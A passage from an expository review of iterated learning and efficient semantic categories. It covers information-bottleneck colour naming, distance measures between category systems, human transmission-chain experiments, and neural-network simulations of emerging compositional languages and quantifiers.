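H(U) is the uncertainty before the speaker says anything, and C is the complexity. The error is the divergence between the listener's guess and the ideal guess.

This version is seriously limited because, if the listener is ideal, the last term is zero and every way of grouping relatives is optimal, including one that puts mothers with nephews. The four-colour example has the same problem without the blur, since {1,2}/{3,4} and {1,3}/{2,4} both have an accuracy of 1 bit. The colour results are stronger evidence about categories because the IB account of colour includes which shades people find similar.

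### Efficient systems that no language uses

Many different systems can be about equally efficient. Suppose four colours form a ring, and the idea of each colour assigns probability 0.8 to that colour and 0.1 to each of its neighbours. One system groups the colours as {1,2} and {3,4}, and another groups them as {2,3} and {4,1}. Both have a complexity of 1 bit and an accuracy of about 0.53 bits, and no other pairing does better. But knowing a colour's word in one system doesn't help predict its word in the other. If people used the first system and a model used the second, the model would be exactly as efficient as people but have different concepts.

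Real colour space is less even than this ring, so shifting a language's borders usually makes it less efficient. Many alternatives are still possible. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial systems with three to ten categories each. They picked random colours as category centres, and the closer another colour was to a centre, the more likely it was to get that category's word. They kept only systems within the range of complexity found in the survey.

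All 800 systems were close to the IB curve, and they tended to be more efficient than the real languages. Yet 38% were unlike any language in the survey. That percentage is rough because the cut-off for "unlike" came from just three example pairs, but a stricter cut-off would probably still leave many such systems. This fits the result for shifted systems, because a language can be more efficient than every shifted version of itself and still be less efficient than a system with a different layout.

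Languages with three colour terms are an exception. The optimal three-term system differs from the ones people use, so a more human-like system would be slightly less efficient.

Neural networks can also develop efficient colour categories. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game, and the networks reached trade-offs very similar to those of human languages. The researchers concluded that efficient colour naming may be a general property of communication with discrete symbols. However, Carlsson and colleagues point out that some of the networks' categories differed from human ones.

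### Measuring the match between two systems

To find out whether a system is human-like, researchers have to compare it with human systems directly. A common measure is the normalised information distance (NID):

NID(A,B) = 1 − I(A;B) / max[H(A), H(B)].

I(A;B) is how much knowing a colour's word in system A reduces uncertainty about its word in system B, and H is the entropy of each system's words. NID is 0 when two systems group the colours identically and 1 when they are unrelated. It depends only on how the colours are grouped, so researchers can compare a system of made-up words with English.

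The two systems on the ring have an NID of 1. Splitting the second category of {1,2}/{3,4} in two gives a system that has an entropy of 1.5 bits and shares 1 bit of information with the old one, so the NID between them is 1 − 1/1.5, or about 0.33. The one-word system has an NID of 1 from every system with more than one word, although its efficiency loss is zero.

Zaslavsky and colleagues measured how far each language was from its matching optimal system, using a version of NID for soft borders that compares naming probabilities instead of only the most common word for each colour. The average distance was 0.18, compared with 0.47 under the theory that counts words. So fully optimal systems often resemble real languages, even though many nearly optimal ones don't.

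Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, recommend normalized information distance (NID) as a general measure, partly because it is a true distance and always lies between 0 and 1. They also warn that such scores need a correction for chance when there are few items for the number of categories. With eight items in six categories, for example, even two random systems would seem quite similar.

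Results also depend on which human systems researchers compare against. Carlsson and colleagues measured the distance to the most similar language in the survey. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) averaged the similarity over all the survey's languages. A perfect copy of one language would have a distance of 0 on the first measure but could score poorly on the second, because human languages differ so much.

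NID also doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is. Suppose one model labels ten greenish blues "green", and another gives that label to ten blues that no person would call green. If the two models otherwise agree with English, they have the same NID from it, although people would find the second model's labels much stranger.

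## Experiments with chains of people

Simulated learners have whatever biases their programmers give them. As Kirby explains, this raised two worries about the early simulations of iterated learning: people's biases might be different, and the changes might take far too long to matter outside a computer. Experimenters could check both by putting people in the chain.

In 2007, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky had chains of people pass on mathematical functions, which describe how one quantity depends on another. According to Guo and colleagues, the chains settled within one to four generations on positive linear functions, in which the two quantities rise together along a straight line, whatever function they started from.

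Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2008) used category structures that psychologists already knew to be easy or hard for people, and the easy ones became more common along the chains. The experimenters knew this bias beforehand, so the experiment was a check on the method.

### Languages that lose their words

In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked students to learn an "alien" language for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. At the start of a chain, every picture had its own random word of two to four syllables, such as *kihemiwi*. A participant studied 14 of the pictures with their words, six times each, and then typed a word for all 27. The experimenters used about half of these answers to teach the next participant. They ran four chains of ten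 people, and no one guessed that they were part of a chain.

The 27 words dwindled to two in one chain, four in two others and five in the last. Some later participants gave every picture the same word as the person before them, including the 13 pictures they had never studied. Having fewer words to memorise can't alone explain this. They could do it because each word had come to cover a set of similar pictures. In one chain, by the eighth generation, *tuge* meant anything that moved horizontally and *poi* anything that spiralled, while bouncing figures had one word for each shape. A learner who spots these rules in a few examples can apply them to new pictures.

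All four chains stopped distinguishing colours. One participant concluded that "color is not important to these aliens". Kirby and colleagues link this to the shape bias, a tendency to expect words to refer to an object's shape rather than its colour or texture. Silvey, Kirby and Smith reached a similar conclusion about which distinctions survive in *Word meanings evolve to selectively preserve distinctions on salient dimensions*.

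The team then ran four more chains with one change. If a word in the training set applied to several pictures, they kept one of these pictures at random and removed the rest. People could still use one word for many pictures, but the next participant would see it with only one of them. The participants knew nothing about this filter, and their task was the same as before. After ten generations, these chains had 12, 12, 16 and 23 words, and the words had developed parts. In one chain, words for blue figures began with *l*, words for spiralling figures ended in *pilu*, and the middle of the word indicated the shape. This structure, called compositionality, lets a learner work out a distinct word for a picture they have never seen.

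A reanalysis in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) estimates the tenth-generation difference at 0.45 words per picture, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.74. So the filter clearly helped, but four chains of each kind are too few to tell how much. Whenever the filter removed pictures, participants saw fewer than 14, which narrowed the transmission bottleneck and could account for part of the difference.

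### Colours and triangles

In the colour experiment by Xu and colleagues, 20 of the 30 chains started from a random division, with four for each vocabulary size from two words to six. The team measured how far each system was from real languages using the variation of information,

VI(A,B) = H(A) + H(B) − 2·I(A;B),

which, like the NID, is zero when two systems group the colours identically. The average distance between the random chains and the languages of the World Colour Survey fell quickly. From the fourth generation on, it was statistically indistinguishable from the average distance between two languages in the survey. Chains with three words tended to develop one for dark colours, one for light colours and one for reds, as real languages with three colour terms usually do.

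All the participants spoke English, so they might simply have been recreating English colour categories. To check, Xu and colleagues asked nine other English speakers to sort the colours into black, white, red, green, yellow and blue. The chains' final systems differed more from these nine sortings than the sortings did from each other. This control is fairly weak, because a chain with two or three words was bound to differ from a six-word English sorting, even if its participants had just lumped English categories together. The chains also moved closer to English over time, though not as close as English speakers are to one another.

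Colours and moving shapes vary along obvious dimensions. Carr, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World*, wanted shapes without ready-made categories, so they drew triangles by joining three random points, which allows about six quadrillion possibilities. Each participant learned the previous person's words for 48 triangles and then named 96 new ones. The next person learned the names for half of these. Everyone named the same triangles in the other half, so that the team could compare generations.

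Participants named only triangles they had not studied, so every answer was a generalisation. In three of the four chains of ten people, the number of different words for the shared set of 48 triangles fell from 48 to six or seven. In the fourth, every triangle ended up being called *mika*. The participants divided up the triangles without any hint from the experimenters.

### Sequences without meanings

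Part of this could be a habit that people bring from language. Arnon and Kirby (2024), in *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, analysed chains in which there was no language to learn. Participants watched 12 coloured lights flash in sequence and immediately tried to repeat the pattern by pressing buttons. They went through a set of 60 sequences twice, and their second attempts became the next person's set. In six chains of ten people, the copying error fell by an average of about 0.023 per generation, on a scale from 0 (a perfect copy) to 1 (nothing in common with the original). Recurring chunks of colours appeared, and a few became much more common than the rest, as some words are in real languages.

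Nakata and Takezawa (2023), in *Hierarchical structures emerge from the cultural transmission*, used the same game to compare chains with single learners. In their first experiment, they ran ten chains of ten people and had 20 individuals play ten rounds alone, unknowingly copying their own earlier answers from the second round on. The sequences became more structured in both groups, but more so in the chains, even though the individuals' accuracy improved faster. Better copying therefore can't fully explain the extra structure. A second experiment, with 15 chains and 30 individuals, changed the order of the sequences in each generation to check whether the findings were robust.

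This comparison is the closest human counterpart to choosing between restarting a model in every generation and carrying its weights forward. It suggests that fresh learners impose more structure than one learner who repeatedly copies their own output. But each member of a chain copied 60 sequences, while the individuals copied 30 per round. Remembering each sequence separately is probably harder with a larger set, which could explain some of the difference.

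### Informative or only simple?

Participants in all these experiments had no partner to talk to, yet their categories often became more orderly. Researchers disagree about why. People may expect words to be useful to a listener and so prefer informative systems even when they are only learning. Alternatively, they may prefer simple systems, which sometimes happen to be informative.

Guha, Carstensen and Regier (2014), in *Language evolution in the lab tends toward informative communication*, supported the first view. Carstensen, Xu, Smith and Regier made a longer case for it in 2015, which Carr, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Simplicity and informativeness in semantic category systems*, describe and dispute. Both sides measured informativeness by communicative cost:

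cost = Σ p(m)·log₂[1/p(m|C)].

Here p(m) is how often speakers need to express meaning m, C is the category that includes m, and p(m|C) is the probability that a listener who hears the word for C guesses m. A lower cost means a more informative system.

Carstensen and colleagues found that the information lost in communication fell along the colour chains. It also fell in a new experiment with pictures of spatial relations, from about 5.8 to 5.5 bits over ten generations. They concluded that learners are biased towards informative systems. Fedzechkina, Jaeger and Newport had reached a similar view in 2012, after finding that adults changed artificial languages in ways that seemed to balance effort against ambiguity.

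Carr and colleagues objected that a preference for simplicity would also lower the cost, because simple categories group similar things together. To separate the two explanations, they needed items for which the simplest system and the most informative one differ. They used a grid of 64 circles in eight sizes, each with a line inside at one of eight angles. People can easily attend to the line's angle and ignore the circle's size, so a learner who prefers simplicity should cut the grid into stripes along one dimension and perhaps drop some words. A learner who strongly prefers informative systems should keep all four words and cut the grid into quadrants, the most compact arrangement.

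The difference in cost is small, as one can calculate from their model of the listener, whose guesses concentrate near the centre of a category:

| Division of the 64 circles | Words | Cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scatter | 4 | 5.0 |
| Quadrants | 4 | 4.2 |
| Stripes | 4 | 4.3 |
| Stripes | 3 | 4.6 |
| Two halves | 2 | 5.1 |
| One word for everything | 1 | 6.0 |

Reorganizing a random system into three stripes lowers the cost, even though a word disappears. The cost rises above its starting value only if the system loses another word.

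Carr and colleagues recruited 224 people online for 12 chains. Each person saw 32 of the circles, four times each, and then labelled all 64 with up to four made-up words. Every chain ran for at least ten generations and stopped once two people in a row had produced identical systems. One chain ended with four words, eight with three, one with two, and two with a single word for everything. The ten chains with more than one word all divided the circles into stripes rather than quadrants, eight by angle and two by size.

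Over the first ten generations, the description length of the systems fell by about 23 bits per generation, but the average cost stayed flat. A flat average can hide differences between systems. If the final systems had been perfectly even stripes, the costs in the table would average 4.9 bits, almost the same as at the start, even though nine of the 12 systems would be more informative than the random ones. The three with fewer words would cancel most of that gain.

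The team also fitted two kinds of Bayesian learner to people's answers, one with a prior for simple systems and one with a prior for informative systems. They left out 56 people whose answers bore little relation to what they had seen. The simplicity prior fitted much better, with a log-likelihood (a measure of fit where higher is better) of −11,323, compared with −17,283 for the informativeness prior. This result applies only to these particular definitions of the two biases.

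If learners prefer simplicity, the chains that Carstensen and colleagues studied should have lost words too. Carr and colleagues argue that the colour experiment forced people to use a set number of words, although Xu and colleagues describe that number as a maximum. Carr and colleagues' explanation for the spatial experiment is more convincing. Participants in that experiment studied every item, so little was lost from one person to the next. When Carr and colleagues simulated learners with a simplicity bias under similar conditions, the communicative cost fell from 5 to about 4.7 bits in ten generations, much as it had in the real chains. Over 100 simulated generations, words gradually disappeared and the cost rose again.

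### The same chains on another measure

Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, reanalysed the colour and circle chains using the IB measures of complexity and accuracy. Two of them had also worked on the circle experiment. In both datasets, the systems moved closer to the IB curve over the generations and became more similar to the optimal systems on it. Most chains ended with a compromise between complexity and accuracy rather than at either extreme.

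The same 12 circle chains stayed flat on one measure and improved on the other, partly because the measures treat lost words differently. Communicative cost rises when categories merge. Efficiency loss depends only on whether a system is as accurate as its complexity allows, so a chain can lose words without its efficiency loss rising.

Another reason is how they measured similarity between circles. Carr and colleagues treated a step in angle and a step in size as equal. Imel and colleagues used

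d = α·(difference in angle)² + (1 − α)·(difference in size)².

Imel and colleagues tried 11 values of α and chose 0.7, which gave the best fit for six of the 12 chains. At this value, angle matters more than size, so stripes by angle are more informative. The two chains that had settled on size ended some distance from the curve. The researchers argue that a fixed α can't create a trend across generations, but a value chosen to suit the chains could still make their improvement look larger. They call this version of the model an initial exploration and plan to base a later one on people's similarity judgements.

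They also compared each chain's final system with 1,000 shuffled versions of it. In each experiment, the systems from all but two chains did better than every shuffled version. For the circles, the two exceptions must be the chains with a single word, since shuffling doesn't change their systems. This test shows that the systems are far from random, but shuffling breaks up compact categories, so a learner who only wanted simplicity would pass it too. Comparing the systems with rotated versions, as Xu and colleagues did with colours, is a harder test because rotation leaves the categories just as compact.

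People perceive a colour's hue, brightness and saturation as a single whole, so psychologists call these dimensions integral, while the size and angle of the circles are separable. Carr and colleagues point out that with integral dimensions, a sensible measure of simplicity would favour compact categories, which are also the informative ones. Colour chains therefore can't settle the dispute, however closely they approach the IB curve.

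The circle experiment is the better test of what learners prefer, and its stripes and lost words are evidence that they prefer simplicity. Imel and colleagues suggest that people may still have a flexible preference for informative systems that is weak when they have no one to talk to. They also say that the experimental design could have produced their result. For example, both experiments started with words spread evenly over the items, and the circle chains stopped as soon as two people agreed.

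### When someone has to understand

In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015), Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith used simulations and laboratory experiments to study how learning and communication shape language. They concluded that structure arises from a trade-off between the two. Learning favours languages that people can compress into a few rules, while communication favours languages that keep meanings apart, because a speaker who uses one word for everything is hard to understand.

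The triangle experiments show that a filter cannot always replace a listener. When Carr and colleagues used a filter like the one from 2008, no compositional structure appeared. They suspect that the 2008 result depended on having exactly three shapes, three colours and three movements, each of which could easily get its own syllable. In another experiment, participants also used the language to communicate, and structure developed inside the words. It was less regular than in the 2008 language and more like the word structure of natural languages.

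This is a reason not to treat filtered training data as equivalent to communication. A filter that removes duplicates keeps words distinct, but it doesn't check, as a listener does, whether anyone can work out what a new word means.

Silvey, Kirby and Smith (2019) compared four situations: people sorting items alone, pairs playing communication games, chains of learners, and chains whose members also played the games. According to Carr and colleagues, communication alone turned out not to be the best way to get categories that work well for communication. Chains of learners produced compact categories, which helped listeners as a side effect. In an earlier experiment by Silvey, pairs who talked about 25 gradually changing polygons taught the next pair. Over five generations, the pairs' systems made fewer distinctions and became easier to learn and more convex.

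The same result can arise in other ways. Carr and colleagues note that a game can reward guessing a similar colour more than guessing a very different one. Speakers then have a reason to group similar things, even if they have no preference for simplicity. Kempe, Gauvrit and colleagues (2021), in *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity*, cite studies in which compositional languages emerged without new generations, as when many people communicated in a large network. A compositional or compact system is therefore poor evidence about which pressure produced it, and experimenters have to add and remove the pressures separately to find out.

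### Unpredictable variation

Languages often have several ways to say the same thing, and which one a speaker chooses usually depends on the neighbouring words, the situation or who is speaking. In regularisation, learners reduce unpredictable variation or make it predictable.

Children regularise more than adults. In experiments by Hudson Kam and Newport, which Smith and colleagues review, six-year-olds who heard several forms used at random tended to keep just one. Adults were more likely to reproduce the mixture they had heard, which psychologists call probability matching. But adults regularise more when there are many competing forms, or when they have reason to think the speaker was making mistakes.

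Chains of adults make a language more regular even when most individuals do not. Smith and Wonnacott (2010) taught people a small language for describing scenes with one or two animals. When there were two, a plural marker followed the noun, sometimes *fip* and sometimes *tay*, with no pattern. Most individuals reproduced this mixture fairly faithfully. After five generations, however, the most common outcome was that some nouns always took *fip* and others always took *tay*. In other chains, one marker disappeared. The change began when someone happened to use *fip* a little too often with one noun, and the next person noticed the tendency and exaggerated it.

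Reali and Griffiths had found the same loss of variation in 2009 with names for objects, and fitted a Bayesian model to it. In the version that Smith and colleagues use, a learner who hears a marker n times in N uses of a noun expects it, on average, with probability

(n + α)/(N + 2α).

The number α describes the learner's prior, and a value below 1 means the learner expects each noun to appear mostly with one marker. Reali and Griffiths found that 0.26 fitted people best. A learner with this prior who hears *fip* four times out of six expects it 65% of the time, which is so close to the 67% they heard that an experimenter would hardly notice any bias.

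Suppose each learner samples from the posterior and produces six uses of the noun for the next learner. The probability that a learner uses the same marker all six times is about 18% for the first learner and rises to about 62% in a long chain. A bias that barely shows in one person's average answer can therefore dominate a chain's output.

Learning from several people can prevent this. Smith and colleagues simulated generations of two, five or ten people, each of whom learned from everything the previous generation had produced, and ran a matching experiment with adults. If one person overuses *fip* with a noun and another overuses *tay* with the same noun, their combined examples still look random. A population can then keep its variation even though every member is biased against it. Something similar might happen when a student model learns from several teachers with different quirks,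 as long as developers mix the teachers' answers on the same kinds of question.

### Limits of the human evidence

Nearly all the participants were adults who already spoke at least one language. Kirby and colleagues argue that participants' first languages can't fully explain the 2008 results, because similar participants produced ambiguous words without the filter and compositional ones with it. This shows that the conditions of transmission matter, but not that people who had never used a language with prefixes and suffixes would have invented words like those for the blue and spiralling figures. Xu and colleagues say a proper test of their result would need speakers of many languages, including people from non-industrial societies, which would be as hard as repeating the World Colour Survey.

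Chains of children have given mixed results. In *Language evolution in the lab*, a study of child learners, children made more mistakes than adults, but their languages still became easier to learn. The increase in structure was not significant. Kempe and colleagues report that earlier chains of children produced no clear structure with sequences of tones, while a study with gestures found some. They suspect that memory is part of the reason, since a tone fades at once. If children's biases differ from adults', chains of university students may be a poor guide to how languages formed.

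Participants also bring prior knowledge to the tasks. Someone who types invented syllables already knows the letters and how they usually combine. Kempe and colleagues tried to avoid this by using sequences built from only two kinds of element, sounds in one experiment and images in another. Reusable building blocks developed only in the sounds. In the chains of ten generations, compositionality (links between parts of the signals and parts of the meanings) increased for several generations and then declined, so chains of five generations would have shown only the increase.

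Ten generations is nevertheless typical. The colour chains had 13 and the plural-marker chains had five. Even the longest circle chain had only 35, and Carr and colleagues expect that the systems would have become simpler still if all 12 chains had run for 50 generations. Short chains show which way a system moves, but they are weak evidence about where it would settle.

The bottleneck varies as much as the length of the chain. Some experimenters withhold half of the items, while others show all of them and rely on people to forget. Kirby and colleagues presented each item six times in 2008, and the triangle study presented each one three times. Kempe and colleagues warn that repetition may encourage people to memorise items one by one instead of looking for patterns. These differences make it risky to compare the speed of change in two experiments, even if both ran for ten generations.

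The sets of meanings in these experiments are tiny compared with a real vocabulary. With 27 pictures or 64 circles, two or three rules can describe the whole set, and a single word can end up being used for every meaning. In a real language, a learner who confuses two kinds of bird still has thousands of other words. The filter failed with triangles, which suggests that even a modest change in the set of meanings can change the outcome.

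Most experiments also treat their participants as interchangeable. *Iterated Learning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists as an open question what happens when learners have different biases. In the circle experiment, for example, two chains settled on size and eight on angle. The recorded answers alone can't show whether those two chains happened to include people who cared more about size, or whether an early accident pushed everyone after it toward size.

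## Simulations and small neural networks

A simulated learner can start with no knowledge of any language, unlike an adult volunteer. Programmers can also run chains for hundreds of generations and change one part of the learner at a time.

### Kirby's simulation

*Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (Perkins, 2021) describes a simulation that Kirby published in 2001. The simulated learners named combinations of two attributes, such as a colour and a shape. Each attribute had five values, which gave 25 meanings, and each meaning started with its own random string of letters. A learner saw the strings for some of the meanings and stored a rule for each one that its existing rules didn't cover. It then merged rules wherever a smaller set could produce the same strings. When it became the teacher, it had to produce strings for meanings it had never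 seen.

The language became compositional over the generations. In one example, the five values of the first attribute came to be expressed as *q*, *bgu*, *l*, *k* and *ixc*, and those of the second as *da*, *r*, *a*, *u* and *p*. These ten pieces combined to form all 25 strings, from *qda* to *ixcp*.

Reusable rules have more chances to get through the bottleneck. Suppose each learner sees 12 of the 25 meanings, chosen at random. A rule for a single meaning gets through 48% of the time, so it has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting ten generations. A rule for "red" can get through if any of the five red shapes appears, which happens about 98% of the time, so it has about a 78% chance of lasting that long.

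Kirby wrote the merging rules by hand. In *An iterated learning model of language change*, Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton (2024) point out that this made it hard to separate the rules' effect from that of transmission. Neural networks have no such rules, but when Perkins simply replaced the grammar with a network, nearly every meaning ended up with the same utterance. The languages scored 0.024 on a scale from 0 (all utterances identical) to 1 (all different), whether they had 1,089 meanings or 100,000. Removing duplicates from the teaching data, which had prevented such a collapse in the human languages in 2008, raised the scores only to about 0.04 and 0.05.

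According to Perkins, the language collapses because each student learns a slightly smoothed copy of its teacher's, and the smoothing adds up until no distinctions are left. He prevented this by adding a second network that translated utterances back into meanings. Training the two networks together to recover the original meaning forced the utterances to differ. Compositionality then improved only modestly.

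### A new speaker and a new listener

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, gave each speaker a partner. There were 64 objects, with eight colours and eight shapes. The speaker network saw one object and sent a short string of letters, and the listener network used it to pick the object out of a line-up. Each generation had four steps:

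1. The program created a new speaker and a new listener with random weights.
2. The speaker trained briefly to imitate the previous speaker's messages. The listener then practised with this speaker, whose weights stayed fixed.
3. The two played the game together, and both adjusted their weights when they succeeded.
4. The speaker produced messages for the objects, and these became the next speaker's teaching data.

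The game itself doesn't require compositionality, because any code that gives each object a different message works. With two-letter messages from an eight-letter alphabet, there are about 10⁸⁹ such codes. Only about 3 billion of them use one letter for colour and the other for shape.

The team measured structure with topographic similarity (ρ), the correlation between how different two objects are and how different their messages are, calculated over all pairs of objects. A perfectly compositional code has a ρ of 1, and an arbitrary one has a ρ near 0.

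In one chain that replaced both networks in every generation, the final language had a ρ of 0.93. With few exceptions, the first letter of each word gave the colour and the second gave the shape, so a blue box was *aa*, a blue circle *ab* and a green circle *eb*. A language from a pair that kept playing without being replaced had a ρ of 0.23.

The difference mattered most for objects that the networks had never encountered in training:

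| Networks replaced in each generation | Success on new objects, 8 of 64 withheld | Success on new objects, 32 of 64 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 10% |
| Listener only | 9% | 12% |
| Speaker only | 60% | 21% |
| Both | 85% | 56% |

In all of these conditions, the networks succeeded at least 94% of the time with the objects they had trained on, so testing only those objects would have shown almost no benefit from the replacements.

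### Why brief imitation favours structure

When a network learns that a blue circle is called *ab*, gradient descent makes *a* more likely as the first letter for a blue circle. The weights it changes also affect similar objects, so *a* becomes more likely as the first letter for a blue box too. This helps in a compositional language where a blue box is *aa*, but in an arbitrary language where a blue box is *ba*, later training has to undo it. A network therefore learns the regular parts of a language before the exceptions.

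Ren and colleagues observed this when they trained speakers on languages with little structure. The ρ of a speaker's messages first rose above that of its teaching data, then fell back as the speaker memorised the exceptions. A speaker whose training stops between the rise and the fall passes on a more regular language than it was taught, and these small gains accumulate.

The length of the imitation phase made a large difference to ρ:

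| Rounds of imitation | Average ρ, generations 71–80 | Success in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 29% |
| 400 | 0.84 | 93% |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 95% |
| 8,000 | 0.84 | 95% |

With 100 rounds, the speaker learned almost nothing from its predecessor, so each generation practically started over. With 8,000, it copied too many exceptions.

Training time was the transmission bottleneck in this experiment, because a speaker could see every object and still not have time to memorise all the messages. A large training set therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful copy. In distillation too, a student might lose irregular details of its teacher's categories if they take too long to learn, even when they appear in the data.

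Brief imitation can't be the whole explanation, though, because even with 8,000 rounds, ρ was far above the roughly 0.3 that networks reached without replacement. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (2022) tracked ρ within each generation and found that the new speaker generally overtook the old one during the game. The paper therefore attributes most of the improvement to the game, whereas Ren and colleagues had assumed that the game only removes ambiguous messages and leaves the average ρ unchanged.

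The two accounts may be compatible. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which revisits this work, describes the networks' bias towards simplicity as an advantage in learning speed. Networks also learn by gradient descent while they play the game, so regular codes could have the same advantage then.

The method was fairly robust. With 72 letters instead of eight, ρ still reached 0.79, even though compositional codes are then a far smaller share of the possible codes. The team also tried to cause a collapse by adding data from a language that uses one message for everything, until more than half of the teaching data came from that language. The chains still developed more structure than networks without replacement, probably because ambiguous messages fail in the game.

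### Colour names from networks

The objects in that game came with ready-made attributes. Carlsson and colleagues applied the same procedure to the 330 colours of the World Colour Survey, which networks have to divide into categories for themselves. The speaker received a colour's position in CIELAB, the colour space based on human perception. The listener heard a word and guessed the colour. Both then received the reward

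r = exp(−0.001·d²),

where d is the distance between the intended colour and the guess. A guess 10 units away earned 0.90, and one 50 units away earned 0.08.

Each new speaker learned from 300 randomly chosen pairs of colours and words, with repeats allowed. The chains started from random systems and ran for up to 250 generations. There were 100 chains for each vocabulary limit from three to ten words, and another 100 with a limit of 100 words.

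The final systems lay close to the IB curve, with a median efficiency loss of 0.07 bits. All were within the complexity range of the survey's languages, even when the networks had 100 words available. They also resembled real languages more closely than the team's randomly generated efficient systems did.

A second test is more informative about human-likeness. The team started new chains from the 302 artificial systems that were efficient but unlike any language in the survey. The average distance to the nearest real language, on the soft-border version of NID, fell from 0.38 to 0.25. Efficiency barely changed, with median loss falling from 0.09 to 0.07 bits. The chains moved towards human categories even when there was little efficiency left to gain.

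With three words, most chains settled on a system like those of real languages with three colour terms, while a smaller group settled on the theoretical optimum. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the human solution is easier to reach by cultural evolution. However, 7% of the four-word systems fell into a group with words for blue and green but no clear word for dark colours, a combination that no language in the survey has.

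To see what each process contributed, the team removed one at a time. Chains that learned without playing the game drifted towards systems simpler than human ones, and about 6% ended with a single word covering all colours. These systems were still fairly efficient for their complexity. When a single pair of networks played the game without a chain, their words were very informative, but their systems were often much more complex than any in the survey.

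These results support Carr and colleagues' view that learning favours simplicity. They also help explain why Carstensen and colleagues saw informative systems emerge from learning alone. However, the pair without a chain played for only one generation, whereas a language in a full chain could go through 250 generations of games, so some of the difference between them might come from the extra play.

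Ease of learning can't explain the result by itself. Carlsson and colleagues also divided the colours by hue alone, which cut the colour chart into vertical stripes. Networks learned these systems as well as they learned human ones, and the stripes were slightly more convex than real colour categories. But the striped systems weren't especially efficient and looked nothing like human ones.

Human perception helped the networks considerably, because CIELAB determined both their input and how the game scored their mistakes. The study therefore shows that learning and communication can lead to human-like categories when the learners' measure of colour similarity matches people's. Networks given raw amounts of red, green and blue light might have developed different categories. Carlsson and colleagues also say they don't yet know which features of the procedure are essential.

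### How many examples a chain needs

Bunyan and colleagues studied how the best bottleneck size depends on the size of the language. In their model, a meaning is a list of n yes-or-no facts and a signal is a list of n two-valued "words", so there are 2ⁿ meanings. Each learner has one network that turns meanings into signals and another that turns signals into meanings. For each example from its teacher, the learner also practises on 20 meanings by turning each into a signal and back. The researchers compare this to a child who watches what is happening, imagines how to describe it and checks the description. Without the second network, the chains collapsed to a single signal, as Perkins's had.

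They counted a language as successful when it scored at least 0.95 on three measures: different meanings had different signals, each fact matched a particular word, and the language hardly changed between generations. The best bottleneck was the number of examples that let a chain reach this point in the fewest generations. It followed a straight line,

best number of examples ≈ 10.5n − 11.6.

For eight facts, this is about 72 of the 256 meanings, or more than a quarter. For 12 facts, it is about 114 of 4,096, or less than 3%. For 20 facts, there were over a million meanings, and 200 examples were enough once the researchers enlarged the networks. A learner of a compositional language has to match n facts to n words, so the number of examples it needs grows with n rather than 2ⁿ.

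More surprisingly, compositional languages also emerged when teachers in the eight-fact model passed on all 256 signals. Because the early languages were ambiguous and irregular, learners failed to master them even after seeing every example, so they still had to generalise. As with brief imitation, imperfect learning had the same effect as a bottleneck.

The model's results also depended on which meanings learners practised on. With 16 facts and 160 examples, chains failed even after 250 generations if learners practised only on the meanings their teachers had described, but succeeded if learners practised on 480 other randomly chosen meanings.

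### Quantifiers

Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021) ran chains on quantifiers, which are words such as *some*, *few* and *every*. If many people ride a heavy bike to work, then many people ride a bike to work. *Few* supports the reverse inference: if few people ride a bike to work, then few people ride a heavy bike to work. A quantifier is monotone if it always supports one of these inferences. *An even number of* supports neither. Linguists have proposed that every simple quantifier in every language is either monotone or a combination of monotone ones, as *exactly three* combines *at least three* and *at most three*.

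*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* describes chains of 300 generations, with ten small networks in each generation. Each network was trained on its parent's judgements of whether a made-up quantifier was true of a limited number of situations (the bottleneck). Its own judgements of new situations were then used to train its successors. The quantifiers were random at first, and random quantifiers are hardly ever close to monotone. But under many settings of the bottleneck and training time, the degree of monotonicity rose to nearly 1, its maximum.

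Individual networks already have this bias. In a separate experiment with thirty training runs, networks regularly learned *at least 4* faster than *at least 6 or at most 2*. People seem to share the bias. Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik found in 2026 that adults learned a new word better when it meant *at least 3* than when it meant *an even number of*. The networks had never seen human language, so their bias arose from training alone.

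The learners in these chains didn't have to communicate with each other, though. A word that is true of every situation is monotone but useless for communication, so a high monotonicity score doesn't show that a quantifier is informative.

### Replacing networks to improve them

Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, used generational replacement to train a model to answer questions about pictures, a task called visual question answering. One network translated the question into a program, and another ran the program on the picture to get an answer. The team treated the programs as a language between the two networks. In each generation, a new translator briefly imitated the old one's programs, then trained on the questions together with the network that ran the programs.

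The team trained networks on seven types of question about simple shapes and tested them on five others. With 20 human-written programs as a guide, replacement raised accuracy on the new types from 61% to 86%, although the three runs varied widely. With 135 programs, replacement raised accuracy from 69% to 97%.

On a larger set of nearly 700,000 questions, the team tested two designs on seven kinds of new question. Both improved on six kinds and got worse on the seventh, where one design fell from 40% to 34%. The results varied so much between runs that this drop could be due to chance.

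The method had two main limitations. The network that ran the programs took more than a day to train on the larger set, so the team kept it across generations and replaced only the translator, even though keeping it had made results worse in the smaller experiments. The method also depended on human-written programs, because the team found it infeasible to get compositional programs in this task without any. These human examples constrained the programs in every generation.

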